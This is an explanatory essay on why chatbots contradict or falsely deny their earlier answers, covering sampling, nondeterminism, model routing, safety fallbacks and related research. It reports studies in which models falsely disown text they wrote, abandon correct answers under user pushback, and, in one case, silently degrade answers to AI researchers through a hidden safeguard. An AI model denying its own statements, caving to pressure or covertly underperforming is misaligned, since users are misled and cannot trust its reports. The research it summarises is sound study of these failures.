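Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" with probability *p* and otherwise with "no". Two independent runs disagree if the first gives "yes" and the second "no", or the other way round, so the probability of disagreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.7, this is

$$2\times0.7\times0.3=0.42.$$

A model that answers "yes" with probability *p* = 0.7 and "no" otherwise contradicts itself in 42% of pairs of independent runs. The figure falls to 18% when *p* is 0.9 and to about 2% when *p* is 0.99. It is highest, at 50%, when the two answers are equally likely.

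More runs make a disagreement more likely. With *p* = 0.7, the chance that five runs all give the same answer is 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵, or 17%, so a user who asks five times has an 83% chance of seeing both answers. With more than two possible answers, the chance that two runs differ is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. In the refund example, this chance is 53% at *T* = 1 and 24% at *T* = 0.5.

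These formulas apply when neither run has the other's answer in its context. This is true of a regenerated answer, which starts a new branch, of answers given to two different customers, and of separate chats that no memory feature connects. In all of these cases, random sampling is enough to explain why one answer gives 30 days and the other gives 14.

### Contradictions within one chat

Within a single chat, the first answer is normally in the context when the model writes the second, so the two are not independent. If the model sticks to its earlier answer 98% of the time, the chance of a contradiction is 2%, even if the two possible answers originally had probabilities of 70% and 30%. The chance would be 42% only if the earlier answer had no effect at all. A contradiction within one chat therefore requires both sampling and a model that gives its earlier answer too little weight.

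Evidence is limited on how much an earlier answer makes a model's later answers more consistent. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compares exact repeats of a prompt with runs that reuse previous answers. At temperature zero, the share of distinct outputs fell with reuse from 0.24 to 0.20 for GPT-4o mini, but rose from 0.09 to 0.10 for a small Llama model. These differences are small, the models are older, and distinct outputs may differ only in wording. Laban and colleagues found a stronger effect, as the models they tested often relied too heavily on an early answer.

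A model can also abandon an answer that is still in its context. In *Who Flips?* (2026), models read a counterargument after answering a question correctly. The most stable, Qwen3.5-35B, changed 17.5% of its correct answers, and the least stable, Llama-3.1-8B, changed 97.3%. These changes are mostly not due to chance, because the counterargument gives the model a reason to change. The model is also changing its answer rather than denying that it gave the earlier one.

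The effects of chance and pressure are hard to separate on questions where the model was close to an even split before anyone objected, so *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) looks at those questions separately. It also finds that one of Anthropic's Haiku models gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones when the user stated an opinion, but did the reverse when the user only expressed doubt. "I think you said 30 days" and "Are you sure?" may therefore have different effects on the shop's chatbot.

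Small risks also add up over a long chat. If 20 replies each have an independent 1% chance of contradicting something earlier, the chance of at least one contradiction is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Putting *T* = 0 into the softmax formula would mean dividing by zero, so at that setting software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time. This removes the random draw, so the same prompt should always give the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't.

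The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a model with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the change in order between runs mainly to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the server splits up long sums. The customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even though no text passes between users.

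To test this, the researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters. They generated 1,000 answers at temperature zero, each 1,000 tokens long, and got 80 different texts. The most common text appeared 78 times, so at least 92% of pairs of answers differed.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference was not a contradiction. When the researchers replaced the parts of the software whose results depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

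That is strong evidence for this model and server software, but the fix was slow. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two fixed versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, added the method to it.

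Later work has looked for remedies that require less computation. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation of batching but proposes a different fix. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the LLM-42 system generates text normally, checks it, and redoes any part that fails the check, so the extra work is roughly proportional to how much of the traffic needs repeatable answers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) considers whether further training can make a model less prone to these changes, which occur when the top two scores are close.

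Researchers don't fully agree on the cause. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) partly attributes it to the timing of parallel calculations on the chip, and says that processing one request at a time doesn't guarantee consistent output. Thinking Machines Lab argues that timing has no effect when a model generates text in the ordinary way, and it got identical results when it repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times.

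Rounding can change a token only when two scores are almost tied. If "Yes" has a 70% probability and "No" 30%, a tiny error won't reverse them. The error is more likely to change a minor word, possibly in a reasoning trace, which then leads to a different conclusion. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that reasoning models are especially prone to this, because small differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought.

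Models sometimes change their decisions between runs even at temperature zero. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked three models 500 questions about which side should win a court case, 20 times each. Claude 3.5 sided with each party at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The researchers had chosen cases that divided real judges, so one would expect much lower rates for a simple question about returns. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found that they contained no unsound analysis and differed only in how they weighed the same arguments.

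Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four newer Gemini and Claude models choose the better of two answers, with ten runs per comparison. The verdicts changed at rates from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the model and the test. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was about 5% overall but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once. Ayyagari didn't isolate the cause, so the study measures the variation but doesn't show that batching caused it.

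### How often current models change an answer

Most people use chatbots at the company's default settings. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity through their public websites in July 2026. They sent each service 200 requests for lists, such as lists of board games, and repeated each request 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, collecting 60,000 responses. Two runs of the same request put different items first 32% of the time overall, with rates of 28% for ChatGPT and 34% for both Gemini and Perplexity.

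Two runs that list different items first don't necessarily contradict each other. In about four out of ten such pairs, each list included the other's first item. Sampling may not be the only cause of the differences, since the services could also search the web or send requests to different models. But when two ChatGPT runs used the same search query and cited the same sites, their lists still differed somewhat.

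Summaries can vary even more. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, repeatedly gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer comments and asked for the main themes. The average difference between two runs was 0.765, on a scale where 0 means they found all the same themes and 1 means they had none in common. It fell to 0.104 when the model could look up stored categories instead of inventing its own each time. This is a reason for the camera shop to have its chatbot look up the return period before each answer.

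Models are more consistent when they have to choose from a few fixed answers. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) had models make the same set of judgments about persuasive arguments three times. GPT-5.5 gave the same judgment in all three runs on 89.8% of items, but MiniMax-M2.5 on only 58.5%. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations rated healthcare scenarios ten times per condition. The most common rating accounted for a median of 63% to 84% of runs, depending on the question.

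A model can be much less consistent on a few questions than it is on average. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small GPT models compare pairs of answers at temperature 1. Their verdicts changed about 14% of the time on average, but one model's rate on a single reasoning task was 56%.

Rewording a question can also change the answer. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) turned off random sampling and tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and on paraphrases they had checked for equivalent meaning. In the worst cases, the result on the original wording differed from the majority result for 23% of questions, and 47% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. The newest models tested were from the GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 generation, so current models may do better.

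The form of a yes-or-no question can affect a model's answer more than its content does. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports 1.35 million trials in which ten models were asked about the same moral dilemmas in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning turned off, tended to answer "no" whether it was asked if it approved of an action or if it opposed it, though Huang notes that this result rests on fewer usable answers than planned. If the tendency carried over to questions about a conversation, a customer who asked "Did you tell me 30 days?" could get a "no" that had little to do with the earlier answer.

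None of these studies tested whether a model would deny an earlier statement. Their highest rates come from close decisions or open-ended tasks, whereas an earlier statement such as "You have 30 days" is either in the context or not. Sampling alone should therefore produce fewer denials than these figures might suggest.

### One denial or many

Even rare false denials will reach some users of a widely used chatbot. If a chatbot falsely denies an earlier statement in one run out of 1,000, and a million customers ask about earlier statements, about 1,000 of them will see a denial. Any of them could publish a genuine screenshot, but so could customers of a chatbot that denied its statements 60% of the time. A screenshot chosen because it contains a denial is therefore very weak evidence of which kind of chatbot produced it.

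A replay test, which runs the same context many times, can distinguish the two. In 100 runs, the first chatbot would probably produce no denials and the second about 60. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, so its strength is how often that response occurs, which can't be determined from a single reply.

The frequency has to come from runs with the same settings as the customer's chat. Suppose a reply starts with "No" 51% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0, nearly every run would start with "No", which would make a slight tendency look like a strong one. If the probability were 49%, a test at temperature 0 might miss the denials altogether.

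A high rate of denials also doesn't show what kind of disposition the model has. If 60 out of 100 runs deny the 30-day promise, bad luck is no longer a good explanation. But the model may be biased toward the word "no", which the tester could check by rewording the question. The third answer may also be missing from the context, in which case the model would deny the promise just as often without having learned to evade anything.

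## Routing, fallback and replacement of models in deployed services

A replay test has to use the model that wrote the denial, but several models can contribute to one chat. One might write "You have 30 days to return the camera" in the third answer, and another might write "I never said 30 days" in the fortieth. The customer sees a single chat window and may not know that the model changed.

Sometimes the user switches models during a chat. Anthropic lets users of Claude's apps do this at any point, starting with the next response. In other cases the service switches models. A router is software that decides which model answers a given message, often based on how difficult or sensitive the message is. A fallback model answers when the first model is unavailable, over its limit or blocked by a safeguard. Companies also retire old models, and a chat that began on one may continue on its successor.

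### What the new model receives

The new model usually gets the visible messages, including its predecessor's answers. Those answers normally have the same "assistant" label as its own and no model name, so nothing shows that another model wrote "You have 30 days".

When a chat switches models, the new model may not receive the old model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe how this works for Claude Fable 5.2, launched in November 2026. On the company's API, a chat that moves to Fable 5.2 keeps the reasoning of other Claude models, but when a chat moves from Fable 5.2 to another model, the API drops Fable's reasoning and the request still succeeds.

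Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a switch can also happen partway through an answer. If the app shows text as it arrives, a developer can have a second model continue from what the first had written. The second model receives the unfinished text but not the reasoning or tool calls behind it. Anthropic advises developers who write their own retry to discard the unfinished answer. If the app has already displayed "You have 30 days" from that answer, the customer has read a promise that later requests to the model don't include.

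Instructions may or may not carry over when a service switches models. Anthropic's automatic fallback runs the same request, including the system prompt, on the second model. But a shop that builds its own router might keep separate instructions for each model. If staff updated only one set when the return period fell to 14 days, the answer would depend on which model the customer got.

The new model may also have a smaller context window. In the earlier calculation for ChatGPT's Plus plan, 60 exchanges fit in the window for instant answers and 312 in the window for reasoning. If the app simply drops the oldest messages, a switch to instant answers at exchange 100 would remove the 30-day promise from the context, and a switch back would restore it. The customer could see ChatGPT acknowledge the promise, deny it and then acknowledge it again.

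### A switch that removed the chatbot's answers

The forum thread *Switching model with Responses API breaks multi-shot context* reports a case in which the new model lost half of the conversation after a developer switched models. The developer sent only the new message each time, because OpenAI's Responses API can find earlier messages from the ID of the previous response. The first two replies came from o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, and the third came from GPT-4o mini, which doesn't.

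The developer used o4-mini for the first two replies and GPT-4o mini for the third. GPT-4o mini's input included the user's earlier messages but not the assistant's, and its reply stated that nothing had been answered before. Logs of the first two replies still contained the answers. The problem didn't occur when the developer used o4-mini for all three replies.

In the camera shop, this fault could lead the chatbot to say "I haven't told you anything about returns yet", which is close to the denial in the example, because its earlier answers would be missing. A developer could avoid the problem by saving all the messages and sending them with each request.

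It isn't clear whether OpenAI intended this. Its help chatbot first called the behaviour an intended limitation, but when the developer asked for documentation, it found none and said this could be a bug. Another participant got an error message when trying a similar switch and found a warning on OpenAI's test page about switching from a reasoning model to one without reasoning, so OpenAI may have known that the combination caused problems. But silently removing only the assistant's messages looks more like a fault than a design choice. The thread contains no reply from an identified OpenAI employee and no report of a fix, so it is also unknown whether OpenAI ever corrected the behaviour.

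### Contradiction and denial after a switch

Two models can each be fairly consistent and still disagree with each other. Suppose model A gives the return period as 30 days with probability *p*ₐ = 0.95, model B does so with probability *p*ᵦ = 0.1, and both otherwise say 14 days. If B ignores A's answer, the chance that they disagree is

$$p_A(1-p_B)+(1-p_A)p_B=0.95\times0.9+0.05\times0.1=0.86.$$

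Two independent runs of A would disagree only 9.5% of the time, and two runs of B would disagree 18% of the time. In a real chat, B receives A's answer as input and may stay consistent with it, so the rate of contradiction after a switch would probably be well below 86%. Switching models can still make a contradiction much more likely.

A switch can also lead the new model to disown an earlier answer. If the customer asks "Did you tell me 30 days?", B might reply that a different model wrote that answer. This is correct if "you" means the model, but the customer almost certainly means the shop's chatbot. B would need some sign of the switch in its context to detect it. A's wording might also be slightly less predictable to B than B's own, as in the entropy experiment, but that experiment didn't test whether a model then disowns the text.

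Like lost reasoning, a switch from model A to model B can't by itself explain why B denies A's promise when B can read it in the context. A would also have had to find the promise there, so B is in nearly the same position. B may overlook text more often than A, or be more inclined to deny it, in which case the switch made the denial more likely but wasn't the whole cause.

### ChatGPT's safety router in 2025

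When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it planned for GPT-5 to replace every other model in ChatGPT so that users wouldn't have to choose one for each task, a spokesperson told VentureBeat. OpenAI later said it would restore GPT-4o and other older models for some users. In late September, people noticed that ChatGPT sometimes answered with a model they hadn't selected.

*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges and the technical data that ChatGPT attached to them. GPT-5 answered the message "Distil that last reply for me". A model called `gpt-5-chat-safety` answered "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", where Nexus was the name Lex's chatbot went by. The attached data is good evidence that different models answered, but weaker evidence that the friendly wording caused the switch, because this comparison rests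 on one pair of messages. Lex was also accusing OpenAI of misleading its customers, so the analysis wasn't neutral.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had begun testing a router that could move sensitive and emotional messages to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for them (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said that the router chose a model for each message separately, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. In a later document from October, OpenAI (2025) said that sensitive parts of a conversation would go to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected Auto or a model without reasoning.

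Accounts differ on whether ChatGPT told users when it switched models. The Decoder reports that it didn't, but a user in the forum thread *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o* reports seeing a message that GPT-5 had answered, while the menu still showed GPT-4o. The message may have appeared only in some versions of the app. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users couldn't turn the router off.

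The router assessed each message separately, so an argument could itself trigger a switch to another model. Suppose GPT-4o promises 30 days, and the customer later writes, "I'm really upset, you told me 30 days". The router might treat this message as emotional and send it to the safety model. The customer would then be arguing with a model that hadn't made the promise but could normally still read it.

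### Asking ChatGPT which model it is

Turley's assurance would be useful in such an argument, but it remains largely untested. His statement gave no figures on how often ChatGPT names the right model, and Lex's analysis identified models from the attached data rather than from what ChatGPT said about itself.

A model has no direct way to look up its own name. It can repeat a name it learned in training or one the software put in its context. Either could be wrong, for example if the system prompt still names the default model after the router has switched to another. Chatbots can also be unreliable about their own company's systems. OpenAI's help chatbot confidently gave a developer a reason for missing history in the Responses API, then withdrew it when asked for a source.

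When a user asks "Which model are you?", a correct reply names the model answering that question, which may not be the one that wrote the disputed answer. If the router sent a random 10% of messages to the safety model, the two would differ in 18% of cases, by the earlier formula for two runs that disagree. The actual router wasn't random, and The Decoder reports that questions about the model's persona or awareness also triggered it. The router could therefore send "Are you the one who told me 30 days?" to the safety model, which might correctly identify itself even though GPT-4o had written the answer.

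A label naming the model behind the disputed answer is better evidence if the service adds it from its own record of what ran. The user should save that label before asking anything else.

### How ChatGPT switches models now

OpenAI has since reduced automatic switching, which could pass a message from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.5 Thinking. In October 2026, OpenAI's help page said that on Plus and Pro plans, Instant stays at the same thinking level even if the user types "think harder", but that ChatGPT could still switch for safety. By December, OpenAI had removed the sentence about safety switching without saying that the practice had ended. Neither version says whether the user sees a label, so it is unclear whether Turley's advice to ask is still the main way to find out about a switch.

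The name in the menu doesn't always identify one model. If a user selects GPT-6, GPT-6 Sol answers at every thinking level from Instant to Extra High, and the level changes how much it reasons. The Pro level uses a different model, GPT-6 Astra. Workplace administrators can also affect which model answers. During the GPT-5.5 period, OpenAI let them redirect the Auto setting's reasoning requests to a smaller model, Thinking mini.

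Usage limits can also cause a switch between models. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT moved Plus and Go users to a mini model after they sent 160 messages in three hours with GPT-5.5, until the limit reset. Subscribers to the $200 Pro plan who reach the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro now move automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking. For other limits on thinking, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT may continue with another available model.

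This explanation is less likely for someone on the free plan. The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* reports that free users can now send unlimited text messages, though limits remain on features such as voice and file uploads.

### Fallback after a safeguard

Anthropic's current documentation is clearer about how responses are labelled. Every request to several recent Claude models goes through automated safety checks, and a flagged request may go to a less capable model. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that a notice then explains the switch and a label on the response names the model that answered. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same arrangement for Opus 5 and 5.5. The table gives the main fallbacks in Claude's apps.

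| Selected model | Flagged subject | Fallback model |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Biology and chemistry | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 and 5.5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | Biology that could also help cause harm | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Development of the most advanced language models | Opus 5 |

The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, memories and search results. For example, a customer using Opus 5.5 might upload a virology protocol and ask which lens to use to photograph the experiment. The protocol could trigger a fallback to Opus 5, even though the question is harmless. The menu then stays on Opus 5 for the rest of the chat unless the customer changes it, so a notice beside one answer may help identify the model that wrote a much later one.

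Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the chat. If they leave it on and manually switch back to Opus 5.5, the protocol, which is still in the conversation, may trigger another fallback.

Anthropic's Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that made the model less effective on requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reports that Anthropic apologised in June and replaced the safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. The company said it had chosen a hidden safeguard because people can probe visible ones for weaknesses. In chats from Fable 5's first days, a safeguard may therefore have affected an answer even if no notice appeared.

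Businesses that build on Claude have to set up fallbacks themselves, and they decide what their customers see. When a fallback occurs, the API's response to the business includes a marker where one model handed over to another. For about an hour afterwards, the service may send requests in that chat straight to the fallback model. Those replies have no handover marker, although the `model` field still names the model that answered. A business that counted only markers might therefore record one answer from the fallback model when there had been ten.

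Anthropic's automatic fallback doesn't cover outages. If a model is overloaded or its server fails, the business using it gets an error, and the business's own software has to handle any switch to another model. A business could therefore have a second switching system whose switches don't appear in Anthropic's fallback records.

OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes a different procedure. An extra check can delay an answer or stop the product from showing it, and the user may see a notice. An earlier version of the document said users could retry with a faster, less capable model, and those who did would know they had changed models. Neither version describes automatic rerouting for these subjects, but OpenAI's October statement about safety switching was general enough to include it.

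### Chats that outlast their model

A chat can also change models while nobody is using it. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and the Instant and Thinking versions of GPT-5 from ChatGPT, as OpenAI (2026) had announced two weeks earlier. It removed GPT-5.1 on 11 March. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that old conversations now continue by default on the closest equivalent among GPT-5.3 Instant and the Thinking and Pro versions of GPT-5.4.

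Suppose GPT-4o told the customer in January that they had 30 days, and the customer reopened the chat in late March. GPT-5.3 Instant would probably have answered. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* says that earlier conversations can carry over to newer models, though tone or style may change. If this conversation carried over, the new model had the old promise in its context, and GPT-4o's retirement would explain a change in tone better than it would explain a false denial.

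The date of a message doesn't always identify the model that wrote it, because the retirements had exceptions. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. A company can also change a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did when it updated the style and quality of GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February. The "Latest" option in ChatGPT's menu has referred to GPT-6 and later GPT-6.2. An export may not show which model wrote a particular message, since the `default_model_slug` field has only one value for the whole conversation.

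Replacement is easier to trace in software that uses a company's API. Once OpenAI shuts down a model in its API, requests to that model fail, so the camera shop's chatbot would stop working until someone chose a successor. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be shut down in this way on 30 November 2026 and recommended Sonnet 5.5 instead. A shop that made this change should be able to find the date in its own records.

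### The right model on the wrong server

Answers can also get worse when the model stays the same but the server running it has the wrong settings. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025. In one, the company's routing software sent short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that ran the same model but were set up for an upcoming context window of one million tokens, which made the answers worse.

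The fault began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it spread requests across its servers, which made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

The 30% figure counts people, so it can be much higher than the share of requests. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a user who sent 45 messages would have a chance of

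$$1-0.992^{45}\approx0.30$$

of at least one error. In fact the errors weren't independent. Routing was "sticky", which means that after one message reached the wrong server, the next messages in that conversation were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had many bad answers while others had none, which made their reports seem contradictory.

Another of the faults could remove the most likely token during sampling. If "Yes" had a probability of 70% and "No" 30%, removing "Yes" would make the answer start with "No" every time, and "I never said 30 days" might follow. Anthropic confirmed this fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The postmortem includes no reports of false denials, so this remains a possible effect.

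A record of model names can rule out a change of model but not faults like these, because it would have correctly shown "Sonnet 4" for every misrouted message. Resending a request later might not reveal the problem either. Anthropic began correcting the routing on 4 September and finished on its own platform by 16 September, so the same request sent after that should have reached the right server. Its engineers couldn't reproduce the sampling fault on Sonnet 4, though they withdrew the change there as a precaution.

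## Denials of text the model could see

Suppose the camera shop's logs show that the fortieth request included the third answer, "You have 30 days to return the camera", with the usual "assistant" label. The model still replied, "I never said 30 days." The denial could be an unlucky sample, or the model may have overlooked the sentence in a long input. Truncation, a switched branch and a missing memory can't explain it, because the request included the answer.

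Other explanations remain. The model may have misreported who wrote the sentence, repeated a stock phrase about having no memory, or gone along with something the customer said. The shop may have instructed it to conceal the promise. The model may also have learned in training to avoid acknowledging statements of that kind, which would be trained evasiveness.

Searches of the research literature found no study that isolates cases where a model falsely denies its own earlier statement while that statement is in its context. The closest experiments test whether models recognise their own messages, keep their answers under pressure or admit errors.

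### Asking a model whether it meant a word

In Lindsey's experiment with forced words, the models were right to call the word an accident. He used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, and had another model count how often the reply disowned the word.

Models disowned the forced word less often when Lindsey added the internal pattern for that word beforehand. He also tried the pattern for an unrelated word, to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. He presents the results as graphs. The paper's success rate of about 20% is for a different task, in which Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had to notice an added concept and name it.

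Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated that other task with large open-source models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify what it was. A model's explanation of why a word was an accident may therefore be less reliable than its judgment that something was wrong.

Disowning a forced word can be accurate because the "assistant" label shows only where the software put the text. One way for a model to judge authorship is to estimate how likely it would have been to write the words itself. Suppose that a share *π* of assistant messages are inserted, that an inserted message would say "30 days" with probability *a*, and that the model would say it with probability *b*. The probability that a "30 days" message was inserted is then

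$$\frac{\pi a}{\pi a+(1-\pi)b}.$$

With *π* = 0.01, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.9, the probability of insertion is about 0.6%, so the model should accept the message as its own. But suppose the shop has since changed its instructions to a 14-day period. Under the new instructions, the model would almost never say "30 days". If *b* is 0.001, the probability of insertion rises to about 83%, and the model would disown a message it wrote. These figures are invented, and no experiment shows that models carry out this calculation, but the example shows how a sensible way of detecting inserted text could produce a false denial when the instructions change.

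### Telling inserted messages from real ones

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could tell their own text from inserted text in whole messages. They wrote 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. Afterwards they asked the model whether any of the assistant's text had been inserted, and it had to answer "me" or "not me".

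Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on their position. It never disowned text it had written itself. Its best balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on inserted text and its own, was about 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The results depended heavily on the question. When the researchers let Opus 4.5 reason more and told it more about the possible tampering, it detected up to 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. But warning models in advance made them disown more of their own text. A customer who asks "Did someone change your earlier answer?" might therefore make a false denial more likely.

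Models can also depart from an inserted answer without denying that they gave it. In 28% of cases in the test with an invented earlier turn, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference without flagging the insertion, so a user would have seen the chatbot contradict itself.

The closest result to the camera customer's complaint comes from another part of the study, which used records of models fixing software. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost regardless of who had written the assistant messages, and it denied writing most of its own successful work. Those denials were false even though the text was in the context, and the subject gave no obvious reason for evasion. However, the question offered only two answers and mentioned that the messages might have been inserted, so the model may tend to choose "not me" in that format.

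Some of the apparent recognition also came from accidental clues. The testing software had added hidden tags to some of GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for its judgment. Removing the tags changed how often models called the messages their own. A shop whose software adds tags to stored answers could unknowingly give its chatbot a similar reason to deny writing those answers.

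Models rarely point out replaced messages unprompted. Wang and colleagues asked 14 models to continue conversations in which an assistant message had been replaced, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on it. In one example, the earlier "assistant" messages contained boasts about committing fraud, and Opus 4.5 replied that they were "not things I would actually say". The denial was correct, and the character the model learned in training may have helped it recognize that the messages weren't its own. The same reasoning would produce a false denial if an unlucky sample had led the model to say something out of character.

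### Losing track of who spoke

A model may also misidentify the speaker even when it doesn't suspect tampering. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested six open-weight models on pairs of words. The user supplied both words in some pairs, and the model had to invent the second word in others. The models then had to say who had supplied each second word.

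Every model correctly identified all of its own words when the question came straight after the word pair. When the question came only after a block of 10 or 20 pairs, accuracy fell to 48% for the models' own words and 66% for the user's. Without feedback on their answers, the models scored 38% on their own words and 76% on the user's.

Much of the 76% came from a tendency to credit the user. A model that answers "the user" with probability *u*, whatever the truth, is right with probability *u* on the user's words and 1 − *u* on its own, so its average is always 50%. The average of 38% and 76% is 57%, so most of the models could barely tell the two sources apart. One version of Gemma 3 credited the user with every one of its own test words in 376 of 400 runs without feedback. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was a clear exception and distinguished the two sources fairly well.

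A shop's chatbot with this bias might tell the customer, "You mentioned 30 days, I didn't," even if no one had trained it to avoid the subject of returns. But none of the six models was a leading one in 2026, and isolated words carry fewer clues than a sentence about a return policy. The researchers also left the context length at the default of Ollama, the program that ran the models, so truncation could account for some of the errors in longer sessions.

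*Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes a similar error in ordinary use and calls it "genitive dissociation". Bensen had been writing a document with a chatbot over many turns when he asked whether "we" were sneaking the wrong material into the methods section. The chatbot replied that "you've been sneaking" it in, though both had contributed. Bensen suggests that models lose track of authorship as a conversation gets longer, especially when responsibility comes up.

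The wording fits his description, but it could also be a careless choice of pronoun. Bensen selected the case from his own sessions and was the only person to assess it. The Claude Code reply that Dwyer reported, "Ha, no that was your message!", more clearly attributes the message to the user, but in that case the software may have mislabeled the message.

### Stock phrases about memory

"I have no memory of previous conversations" is often true in a new chat. A model could learn the phrase from examples in which users ask about another chat, then repeat it when the camera customer writes "You told me earlier", even though the earlier answer is in the current conversation. The model can then make a stronger claim, such as "so I couldn't have told you 30 days".

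This habit wouldn't depend on the topic being returns, so the same phrase should appear if the customer asks what the chatbot said about lenses, or even what the customer said at the start of the chat. Asking "What return period is in your third answer?" instead of "Do you remember telling me 30 days?" might avoid the phrase, because that question doesn't resemble one about memory.

Some evidence suggests that training affects how models answer questions about themselves. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in his experiments, while versions trained to avoid refusals performed better. Those experiments tested reports about internal states, which are much harder to check than a sentence in the transcript. But a model that has learned to be cautious about claiming memory or awareness could plausibly show the same caution on questions it could answer by reading.

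### Giving way to the user

Models often change an answer when a user objects, which is a form of sycophancy. Sycophancy is a poor explanation for the original denial, because the camera customer is insisting that the chatbot did say 30 days. A sycophantic chatbot would agree, correctly in this case.

Pressure in the other direction could produce a false denial. If the customer writes, "The website says 14 days, so you can't have told me 30," the chatbot might reply, "You're right, I never said 30 days." A customer who only objects that 30 days is wrong might instead get a retraction, such as "I was wrong to say 30 days," which still acknowledges the earlier answer. Most experiments on pressure measure changes of this second kind.

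In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five AI assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites another early experiment, in which asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven classification tasks. These results show that the problem is not new, but they come from older models.

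*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* gives more recent figures for eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers replayed a question, the model's answer and one line of pushback, then repeated the request without the pushback to measure how much the pushback itself changed the verdict. The main questions were short moral dilemmas, so most changes weren't clearly right or wrong.

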